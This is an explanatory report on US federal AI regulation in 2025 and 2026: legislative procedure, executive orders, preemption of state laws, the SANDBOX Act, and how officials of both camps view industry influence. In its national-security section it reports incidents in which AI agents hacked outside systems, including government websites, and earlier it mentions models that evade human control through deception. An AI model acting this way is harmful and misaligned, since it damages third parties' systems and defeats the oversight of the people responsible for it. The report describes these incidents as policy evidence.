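# What US public officials say about federal AI regulation, 2025 to 2026, and their shared concern about industry influence

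## How federal AI rules are made and where they stood in January 2025

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States consists of the laws, orders and agency rules that govern how companies build and sell AI systems and how other people use them. In January 2025 there was little federal regulation. Congress had passed no general AI statute, and President Donald Trump had just revoked the main executive order on the subject. Several states had passed their own laws. Over the next two years, officials argued about how much regulation the federal government should add and whether states could keep passing laws in the meantime. Both sides included Republicans and Democrats, and officials on each side accused AI companies of steering the outcome.

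### How a bill becomes law

A member of Congress can circulate a discussion draft for comments before formally introducing a bill. Once introduced, the bill goes to a committee. Four committees matter most for AI. The Senate Commerce Committee handles technology standards and consumer protection. The House and Senate Judiciary committees handle criminal law, copyright and much of the law on who can sue whom. The House Energy and Commerce Committee covers consumer protection, communications and health. Most bills never reach markup, the meeting at which committee members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. The committee's chair largely decides which bills get a hearing and which go on to markup.

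Leaders of the majority party control the next stage. Most bills that reach the House floor do so under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. For most others, the House Rules Committee writes the terms of debate. The committee "effectively operates as an arm of the majority party leadership", according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*, a guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. A united majority can therefore pass a bill in the House without minority votes.

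Passing a bill is harder in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* explains that the majority leader is generally the only senator who can successfully propose what the chamber takes up. Opponents can then filibuster, which means prolonging debate to prevent a final vote. To end a filibuster, sixteen senators file a motion for "cloture", and normally 60 of the 100 senators must vote for it. *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, also from the Congressional Research Service, notes that most bills can be filibustered twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in early 2025, so even if every Republican supported a bill, they would need seven more votes to end a filibuster. The main exception is budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass a bill on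 taxes and spending.

A bill becomes law when both chambers of Congress pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. A widely reported vote in one chamber therefore may not change the law. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue. In June the House passed the KIDS Act, a package that includes rules on chatbots for minors. Neither had become law as of August 3, 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which lists selected bills.

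Sponsors who cannot win floor time or 60 votes for a standalone bill try to attach its text to a bill that Congress can hardly let fail, usually the annual defense authorization bill. Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal AI research, as part of the defense bill for fiscal year 2021. Alvarez (2025) writes in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the liberal Center for American Progress, that House Republican leaders were reportedly considering the defense bill again in November 2025, this time to override state AI laws. This method gives considerable power to the few leaders who negotiate the final text, because other members must then accept or reject the whole bill.

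### What presidents, agencies and states can do alone

A president can act without Congress by issuing an executive order, a binding written instruction to federal agencies. An order can impose duties on private companies only where an existing statute lets the government do so, and the next president can revoke it on the first day in office.

Agencies also have powers under older laws. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives customers about an AI product, as it can for any other product. The Commerce Department controls exports and contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary technical guidance. The institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), most federal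 regulatory work on AI has consisted of using existing powers, asking whether agencies need new ones, and securing voluntary commitments from industry.

States may legislate wherever federal law leaves them room. By late April 2025, legislators in at least 48 states had introduced more than 1,000 bills that mentioned AI in that year's sessions, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited by the Congressional Research Service. That count overstates the activity because it includes commemorative resolutions and bills to set up study groups. Some state laws did put real duties on companies. Colorado passed a consumer protection law for AI in May 2024, and that September California required developers to disclose what data they train their models on. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger bill that would have required developers of the largest models to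 test them for safety before release.

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, in whole or in part. The NO FAKES Act of 2026, a pending bill on digital copies of a person's voice or likeness, would partially preempt state law. According to Steptoe's summary, it would displace state laws on such copies but preserve claims that state law already allowed on January 2, 2025. In the AI debate, a moratorium is a federal ban on states enforcing their own AI laws for a set number of years. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into their tax and spending bill in May 2025. Some officials who accept preemption in principle object to a moratorium because it can stop state rules without putting any federal rule in their place.

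A president cannot preempt state law simply by signing an order. Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 therefore directed agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws and limit those states' access to certain federal funds, as Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reports.

The table lists the main offices and the officials who filled them from 2025. Republicans held the White House and majorities in both chambers of Congress.

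| Office | Holder from 2025 | Main lever over AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| President | Donald Trump | Executive orders; signature or veto |
| Speaker of the House | Mike Johnson | House floor |
| House Democratic leader | Hakeem Jeffries | Minority votes in the House |
| Senate majority leader | John Thune | Senate floor |
| Senate Democratic leader | Chuck Schumer | Votes needed for cloture |
| Chair, Senate Commerce Committee | Ted Cruz | Hearings and markups |
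| Chair, Senate Judiciary Committee | Chuck Grassley | Hearings and markups |
| Chair, House Energy and Commerce Committee | Brett Guthrie | Hearings and markups |
| Secretary of Commerce | Howard Lutnick | Export controls; CAISI |
| Director, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Michael Kratsios | Administration's AI strategy |
| White House special advisor for AI and crypto | David Sacks | Administration's AI strategy |

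### From Executive Order 14110 to Executive Order 14179

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The Congressional Research Service counted over 100 tasks in it for more than 50 agencies, on matters from civil rights to biological weapons. Most of these tasks concerned what the government itself should study, write or buy. The important exception was section 4.2, which used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense, to impose reporting requirements on private companies.

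Those duties applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defined these as broadly trained, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that could perform seriously dangerous tasks well, or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. The developer had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters) and how it protected them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm.

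Officials now more often speak of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and of frontier developers, the companies that make them. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it came out in March 2023, but two years later newer models had passed it. A category whose members keep changing is awkward to write into law, so Biden's order used computing power as a proxy. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, the duties applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster of that size running at its theoretical maximum would reach the general threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because they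 use only part of the maximum.

Section 4.2 gave the government information but no power to refuse. A company that reported a bad test result could still release the model.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, hours after taking office, and the reporting duties ended that day. The Trump administration's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the order as one of 78 revocations, on subjects from climate policy to border policy, and gives no reason specific to AI.

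Trump gave the reason three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which declared it federal policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan and told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agency heads were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. The order placed no duties on AI companies. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump later described this change as the end of a predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". That is a strong description of Biden's order, whose main requirement for developers was to submit reports, although both its supporters and critics had expected more rules to follow from it.

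Policy on the government's own use of AI changed less sharply. Order 14179 gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The April 2025 replacement pressed agencies to adopt AI faster but kept a requirement that they manage its risks, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

### What Congress had done by January 2025

Since 2017, members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills that mention AI. The Congressional Research Service found that fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, and that nearly half of those were provisions inside defense or spending bills. These laws fund research, provide training for federal staff and require agencies to keep inventories of the AI they use. None banned any use of AI or created broad authority to regulate its development or use.

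AI companies were still subject to laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety, which apply to a business whether or not it uses AI. But federal law imposed no duties specific to building a powerful model, such as testing it, publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident.

Congress had already studied AI regulation at length. In the Senate, a bipartisan group published a policy roadmap in May 2024 after nine closed-door forums. The House set up a 24-member task force in February 2024, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Its 273-page report contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, 2025). The task force delivered the report jointly to Speaker Mike Johnson and Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries on December 17, 2024 (Office of Hakeem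 Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, 2024).

Two of the task force's principles bear directly on the later disputes. Its members endorsed sectoral regulation, in which the agency that already oversees a field also oversees AI in that field, as the Food and Drug Administration would for medical devices and banking regulators would for loans. They also advised Congress to proceed in small steps and to ask whether AI had created each problem or existing law already covered it. Other principles called for protecting against AI's harms and keeping people at the center of policy. Members of both parties could sign the report partly because it left the hardest choices open. Axios' *House unveils bipartisan AI report* (2024) observed that it largely offered broad principles instead of prescriptive policy, at a time when Republicans wanted a hands-off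 approach. Sectoral regulation also leaves a gap, since a general-purpose model belongs to no single sector.

### Industry influence and the two camps

In this report, industry influence means any way AI companies affect what officials believe, propose or block. Companies lobby officials, meet them privately and testify at hearings, and their former staff are appointed to government posts. Companies and their executives also give campaign money, some of it through super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

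Regulatory capture is a stronger charge, that rules or regulators have come to serve the industry they should govern. A standard American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the main airline routes from 1938 to 1978 and admitted no new major carrier in that time. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in 1971, concluding that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies the idea to AI. A large company gains a great deal from a favorable rule and will spend heavily to get one, while the cost is spread over millions of people who each have little reason to fight it. Regulators may also depend on the industry for technical knowledge. Dickinson infers that legislators should mostly leave AI to general law, such as liability for harm and contract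 law, because the largest companies would shape any special AI statute to suit themselves.

The theory can also support the opposite conclusion. A company with enough influence to shape a rule may have enough to prevent one, and if it prefers no rule, it benefits when the legislature passes nothing. In either case, a donation or a private meeting shows only that the company had an opportunity to influence officials. Proving capture also requires evidence that officials changed course because of the company, rather than agreeing with it from the start, and that the result favors the company over the public.

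This report sorts officials into two camps, measure by measure. The deregulatory camp favors limiting state rules and placing few binding federal duties on AI companies. The accountability camp favors binding duties, legal liability or government power over the companies. The same official can belong to different camps on different measures. Ted Cruz was in the deregulatory camp when he supported the moratorium on state AI laws, but in the accountability camp when he sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act. That act makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent, including AI-made images, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice. Trump signed it in May 2025, and it is the only enacted law in Steptoe's tracker. The accountability camp also includes members of both parties. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a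 Connecticut Democrat, together sponsored the Senate's GUARD Act, which would make chatbot companies verify their users' ages.

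## The case for light federal regulation and the officials who make it

Officials in the deregulatory camp make five main claims. American leadership in AI brings security and economic growth. China will not slow down if the United States does. Differing state laws raise costs, especially for small firms. Existing law already covers most of the harms AI can cause. Rules written while the technology is still changing lock in mistakes. An official can accept only some of these claims, and members of the camp disagree about how much federal law they want.

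### Leadership and the race with China

Vice President JD Vance gave an early statement of the administration's view at an AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. He had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", according to the law firm Mintz's summary, *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025). He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and promised that American companies would build the most powerful systems at home, on American chips. In July 2025, President Trump pledged to "do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", Fox News reported. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, told reporters that "in order to win the race, you need to have the biggest ecosystem" (Nextgov/FCW's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and ‘ideological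 bias’* (2025)).

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, Senator Ted Cruz argued that if China won the AI race, the world would risk "an order built on surveillance and coercion".

A country that wants to lead in AI can still add rules. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, points to the CHIPS Act, a complex law that supports American chipmaking, and to a Republican bill that would require location tracking in advanced chips so that officials can enforce export controls. Kraus adds that direct limits on AI companies might raise public trust and so speed adoption. The administration partly agrees. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists distrust of the technology, "a complex regulatory landscape," and a lack of clear risk standards among the reasons that large organizations adopt AI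 slowly (full text in the AGORA database of AI policies, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Defenders of light regulation can answer that chip subsidies help American firms and export controls hold back Chinese ones, while duties on developers burden the companies the country wants to win. This argument is stronger against burdensome duties than against light ones, such as reporting test results.

House Speaker Mike Johnson has relied most heavily on the argument that China will not slow its AI development if the United States does. In September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their own products could threaten human existence, Johnson told CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium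 on AI development, as distinct from a ban on state AI laws, for the same reason, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

China's own conduct is mixed evidence for Johnson's argument. The Associated Press' *JD Vance Rails Against 'Excessive' AI Regulation in a Rebuke to Europe* (2025) reports that China signed a statement supporting "responsible" AI at the Paris summit, while the United States declined to sign. China has also had binding rules for public chatbots since August 2023. But the statement was not binding, and a government can police what chatbots tell the public while racing to build stronger models. Johnson's argument is therefore a good argument against a pause that only the United States observes. To use it against mandatory safety testing or accident reports, officials would have to show that these requirements delay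 American models by enough to matter.

### State laws and small firms

At the July 2025 launch of the Action Plan, Trump called for "one common-sense federal standard that supersedes all states" (Spokane Public Radio, 2025). Cruz likewise complains of a patchwork of often-conflicting state rules.

The economic argument is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company must read each law, document its systems and pay lawyers whether it has ten customers or ten million. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, cites an estimate of about $20,000 per company in the first year for a California measure on automated decisions that is similar to Colorado's 2024 law. That is 2 percent of revenue for a firm that takes in $1 million a year and 0.002 percent for one that takes in $1 billion. Each additional state adds to the cost unless the firm can reuse its paperwork. The $20,000 figure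 is a rough guide at best, because the California measure covered larger businesses. Kraus also cites a 2025 survey, commissioned by a trade association, in which 44 percent of US developers said government regulation had delayed their AI products, but the result doesn't separate state rules from federal ones.

Some Democrats share the worry. Representatives Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, founded a caucus in September 2026 to involve small AI businesses in drafting a federal framework (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Sacks went further and accused Anthropic of stoking fear to win rules that hurt startups.

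Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, a Democrat, backed preempting state AI laws, the most contested part of the program. Polis signed Colorado's AI law in 2024 but wrote at the time that the federal government was better placed to regulate AI. When House Republicans proposed their moratorium in 2025, Polis's office told the Reason Foundation that the governor supported "pre-empting state law for several years" so that Congress could write a national policy. Polis gave a consumer reason as well as a business one, saying that a patchwork of state laws "would leave consumers worse off overall". Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025) reports that by December 2025 Polis still wanted a national framework but had become more hopeful that Colorado could repair its own law.

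Not every Democrat who wants national rules wants deregulation. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado also called on Congress to "set national standards for AI", but his aim was to put up "sensible guardrails to protect consumers" (Colorado Public Radio's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* (2025)).

States can shield small firms without Congress. A 2025 amendment to the Colorado law would have exempted businesses with less than $10 million in investment and $5 million in revenue, although legislators shelved it. A harder problem for supporters of light regulation is what would replace state laws. Phil Weiser, Colorado's Democratic attorney general, accepted that a patchwork of state laws has drawbacks but warned against "an ill-defined and broad moratorium" without a federal framework (Weiser, in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*). Senator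 Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was blunter when she abandoned a compromise on the moratorium in July 2025: "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology" (Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*).

Polis favored limiting preemption to a few years to give Congress time to act. But companies that face many state laws have a reason to bargain for a federal one, and they would lose much of that reason as soon as preemption began.

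In November 2026, the National Governors Association proposed that the federal government regulate national risks while states protect consumers, workers and children (Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Humans must stay in control’*). This would spare frontier developers from duplicate safety regimes but do little for a small company selling hiring software in thirty states.

### Existing law and the danger of early rules

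Cruz told a hearing on September 10, 2025, that "conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI." In his prepared remarks, published by the Senate Commerce Committee as *Sen. Cruz: AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*, he notes that judges already apply consumer protection, contract, negligence and copyright law to AI cases. The Federal Trade Commission has also preferred to enforce existing law, according to the law firm Proskauer.

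General law mostly applies after harm has occurred, and a victim who sues must usually prove who caused it and how. That can be difficult with AI because, as the Action Plan concedes, technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". Damages are also a poor remedy for something like a biological attack. Supporters of light regulation can reply that the threat of lawsuits makes companies careful, and that government scientists can test models for extreme dangers without regulating anyone. Still, existing law works only if officials enforce it. The Action Plan ordered a review of every Federal Trade Commission investigation begun under Biden, and told officials to seek changes to past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation".

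Officials in this camp fear acting too soon more than acting too late. Vance promised to avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". The Action Plan calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Their favorite precedent is the internet of the 1990s. Cruz and former senator Phil Gramm argued in 2024 that President Bill Clinton's hands-off policy had "unleashed extraordinary economic growth and prosperity". Kraus thinks this argument has merit but leaves out a good deal. In the same period, the government sued Microsoft under antitrust law, and Congress passed a children's online privacy act. The later results were also not all good. In a 2024 survey, 56 percent of teenagers who used social media said it hurt their sleep, and 5 percent said it helped.

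Cruz also contrasts American restraint with European regulation. Kraus replies that most major EU technology laws came after American companies were already dominant, so those laws cannot explain the whole gap between the two technology industries. Kraus is more persuaded by the argument that European firms struggle with 27 national regimes, but this supports the claim that a patchwork of laws hurts companies, not the claim that early regulation does.

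Colorado offers a more direct test. The state postponed its 2024 law to June 30, 2026. By May 2026, a reworked bill had reached Governor Polis's desk, and he was urging legislators to go easy on a sector he called "very important" for growth (Route Fifty's *Polis tells Colorado lawmakers to go easy on tech regulations* (2026)). By mid-July the state had repealed the original law (Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Critics of early rules can fairly say that companies spent two years unsure of duties the state then rewrote. But the mistake was not permanent. Legislators in other states also adjusted, proposing narrower bills after governors blocked broad ones as too onerous (Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*).

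A federal mistake would last longer, since repealing a statute normally takes the same 60 Senate votes as passing it. This is probably the best reason for federal caution. It applies equally to a federal law that blocks state rules, unless Congress gives that law an expiry date.

### The AI Action Plan

Trump released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, six months after ordering advisers to write it. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and divides the work into three pillars: innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), counted more than 90 policy actions. The plan makes recommendations to agencies and creates no duties for companies by itself. It also does not call for new federal AI laws, according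 to PYMNTS's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*.

America's AI Action Plan names an office for most of its deregulatory tasks. Under the plan, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asks businesses and the public which federal rules hold AI back, and the White House budget office then works with agencies to revise or repeal those rules. Agencies that distribute AI-related money consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funds where state rules might make the money less effective. The Federal Communications Commission examines whether state AI laws interfere with its own powers. The Food and Drug Administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission and other regulators help set up places where companies can test AI tools quickly.

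The plan is milder on state laws than Trump was in his speech at its launch, where he asked for a standard that overrides every state. The plan would withhold money from states with "burdensome" rules but leave states free to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". It defines neither category, so the officials who hand out the grants would decide which laws count as prudent.

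Other parts of the plan expand the government's role. Federal buyers may contract only with developers of language models that are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", a condition that could itself be considered regulation. CAISI works with developers to test whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department explores using location checks on advanced chips to keep them out of rival countries. The firmest requirement is that every institution that takes federal research money must buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

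The administration generally accepts mandatory rules where weapons, foreign rivals or its own purchasing are involved, but it offers companies training frontier models voluntary testing. Sacks presented the plan as a balance, saying the country must win the race but also "avoid Orwellian uses of AI" (News From The States).

### The SANDBOX Act

Kratsios acknowledged in Senate testimony on September 10, 2025, that there are limits to what the executive branch can do. Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act the same day. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try a product under relaxed rules for a limited time. Britain opened one for financial technology in 2016, Arizona and Wyoming followed in 2019, and Utah extended the idea to all industries in 2021. Cruz's version would cover nearly every federal agency. The table lists the bill's main terms, taken from the text of the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act*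 (2025).

| Question | Terms of the bill |
|---|---|
| Who may apply | A person or company under US jurisdiction with a US business, or a plan to set one up; also OSTP's director |
| Who decides first | The head of the agency that enforces the rule, within 90 days, with one possible 30-day extension |
| If the agency misses the deadline | The director presumes that it does not object and may proceed |
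| Who hears appeals | OSTP's director, within 60 days |
| How long a waiver lasts | Two years, with up to four two-year renewals |
| What it can cover | Federal agency rules and guidance, including rules that a statute expressly requires |
| What it cannot cover | Statutes, state laws, and consumers' existing rights to sue for actual damages |

An applicant names each rule it wants waived, describes the benefits of its product, lists the foreseeable risks to health, property and fair dealing, and explains how it will reduce them. If it gets the waiver, it signs an agreement with OSTP and the agency, tells customers that it is operating under a waiver, and reports any harm within 72 hours. The government may not fine or prosecute it under the waived rules while it keeps to the agreement.

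In comments to OSTP, which Kraus reviews, business groups and others have already named rules they dislike. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they refused credit, since some AI models are hard to explain. Business Roundtable objected to applying 2011 guidance on banks' quantitative models to generative AI. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, pointed to transport rules that assume a human driver. The bill's sandbox waivers could not free lenders from giving reasons, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires this and a waiver cannot override a statute.

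Public Citizen, a consumer group, says the bill would grant waivers automatically when an agency is silent and would give OSTP "unprecedented power to override" an agency's refusal (Biometric Update). The claim about automatic waivers is slightly too strong, because OSTP's director would still choose whether to proceed. The claim about overrides is accurate, and the director could even apply for a waiver, be refused by the agency, and then rule on the appeal. Any company could afterward ask to use the waiver. The director would also decide renewals, and would have to grant them unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement. A two-year experiment that the expert agency rejected could therefore run for ten years.

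Cruz replies that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that people who use AI "still have to follow the same laws as everyone else" (Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025)). That is true of statutes and private lawsuits, but not of the waived rules, which competitors outside the program would still have to obey.

The bill also creates a way to change rules permanently. Each year OSTP would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal, and Congress could approve the changes by simple majority in both chambers, with no filibuster. The list would include any rule the director wants repealed "for any reason", whether or not sandbox results support the repeal. Kraus criticizes the bill for doing nothing to favor adapting old rules over deleting them. Self-driving cars, for instance, may need new standards rather than none.

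The US Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, endorsed the bill. Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft had embraced the wider light-touch approach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key GOP Senator Opens AI Regulation Debate Urging a Light Touch* (2025). But as of June 2026 the bill had no Senate cosponsors and had not advanced since its introduction, according to the American Institute of Physics tracker *SANDBOX Act of 2025* (2025).

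### How much federal law the camp would accept

Johnson would prefer no binding federal rules, at least for now. He said in September 2026 that AI companies can regulate themselves. Later that month, he was asked about guardrails hours before a White House meeting with AI executives and answered, "I hope it's voluntary" (Stan (2026), in *'I hope it's voluntary'*). He left some room for later legislation, telling an interviewer that Congress should resist an emergency moratorium because "It's got to be done right" (Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Trump has repeatedly asked for a single federal standard. He also dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "HOAX" in September.

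Blackburn wants federal rules that replace state ones and put obligations on companies. Eight months after helping to defeat the moratorium, she released a draft to create "one federal rulebook for AI", with protections for children, creators, conservatives and communities (Biometric Update). She and Johnson both object to a patchwork of state laws, but they disagree on whether Congress owes the public anything in return for overriding those laws.

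Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-led the House task force, takes a narrower approach, concentrating federal oversight on frontier developers. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft combining this oversight with a three-year preemption of state AI laws (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Obernolte chairs the House Republican Policy Committee, and with Trahan's support, the draft was Republicans' most viable option for federal AI rules before the midterm elections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

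## The case for binding accountability and the officials who make it

Officials who favor binding accountability agree that AI companies should not police themselves, but their concerns differ: harm to children, lost jobs, creators' rights, the authority of states, corporate power, national security, and people losing control of AI. These concerns lead to different laws. For example, a senator worried about teenagers using chatbots may accept a bill that requires age checks but does nothing about hacking.

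### Children, workers and creators

Senator Josh Hawley told reporters in January 2026 that his views hardened after he met parents whose children had come to harm, in some cases suicide, after using AI chatbots. The conversations "convinced me, to my core, that we've got to do something here", he said in Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy*. Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, gave the same reason when he and Hawley introduced a liability bill in September 2025. "Big Tech's time to police itself is over," Durbin said in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.

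Individual cases cannot show how often chatbots cause harm, or whether a particular teenager would have been harmed anyway. They are better evidence for letting families sue than for regulating every chatbot, because a family that sues has to prove only its own case.

Hawley's second concern is jobs, an issue on which he works with Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. "Artificial intelligence is already replacing American workers," Hawley said in a November 2025 statement published by Warner's office (2025). The two senators cited a forecast by an industry executive, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years, according to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025). Hawley also says that data centers, which house the computers that run AI, raise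 household electricity bills.

Senator Josh Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sought to protect creators' rights with a July 2025 bill against training AI models on pirated copyrighted works, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Hawley's office. Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee is a center of the music business, addressed both creators and children in the draft she released on March 18, 2026. She said in her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that "instead of pushing AI amnesty", Trump had rightly asked Congress for federal standards and protections. Her draft would give developers a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. It would also end the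 legal protection websites have for what their users post, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026).

### State authority and corporate power

Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, objects mainly to Washington stopping states from acting. WUSF (2025) reported that in early December 2025 he described a ten-year preemption as telling a "handful of tech companies" to "drive the train" while everyone else went along for the ride. He was then proposing a state "Citizen Bill of Rights" for AI. After Trump signed the order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws, DeSantis said that "clearly we have a right to do this" (Fox Business' *DeSantis says Florida can regulate AI despite Trump’s executive order*).

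DeSantis is right that the order "doesn't apply against the states directly", as he said on December 15 at a roundtable with three parents of children harmed by chatbots, according to Orlando Weekly. But it does let the Justice Department sue states, probably under the constitutional doctrine that limits state interference with interstate trade. DeSantis expected Florida to win such a case. A federal statute preempting state laws would be a much bigger obstacle.

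Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, takes a more conditional position, opposing preemption if the federal standard is too weak. On September 15, 2026, she urged senators to stop saying "the industry can do what it wants" and called for strong federal standards and independent testing (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)). Warner has likewise said preemption makes sense "only if you've got strong guardrails", but he doubts Congress will supply them. He pointed out in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* that the country still has no federal privacy or social media law.

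Other officials focus on the size of the companies. In January 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking for assurances that the company would not seek "an open-ended federal bailout" if its revenue failed to cover its spending (Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026)). The worry is that a company can grow so large that taxpayers have to rescue it. But Warren's letter asked only for a promise, which is weaker than the binding rules this camp usually wants. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, had by then proposed a halt to data center construction, which would limit the companies' growth directly.

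Senator Ed Markey, another Massachusetts Democrat, who helped write the 1998 children's online privacy act, is concerned with what companies do with personal information. In September 2025 he and Cantwell joined Chuck Schumer in sponsoring a bill on "neural data", information recorded from a person's brain or nerves. According to the Congressional Record, the bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how to govern such data. The study may lead to binding rules but would not impose any itself.

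### National security and loss of control

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their models hacked outside systems, including government websites. That September, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI. They wrote that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do to the country's computer networks. They added, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender). An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as running programs or browsing websites.

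These incidents are probably the camp's strongest evidence for federal involvement. A hacked company or agency may have had no dealings with the developer and no chance to choose a safer product, and computer intrusions can easily cross state lines. But the incidents do not show what the government should do, since better security at a company's test site might have prevented some of them without a federal testing program.

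Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want powerful models to have a "kill switch" and the Department of Homeland Security to have the power to order shutdowns. Sanders introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligent AI. Anyone who doubts that people could control such a system will see little use in testing it shortly before release.

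### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

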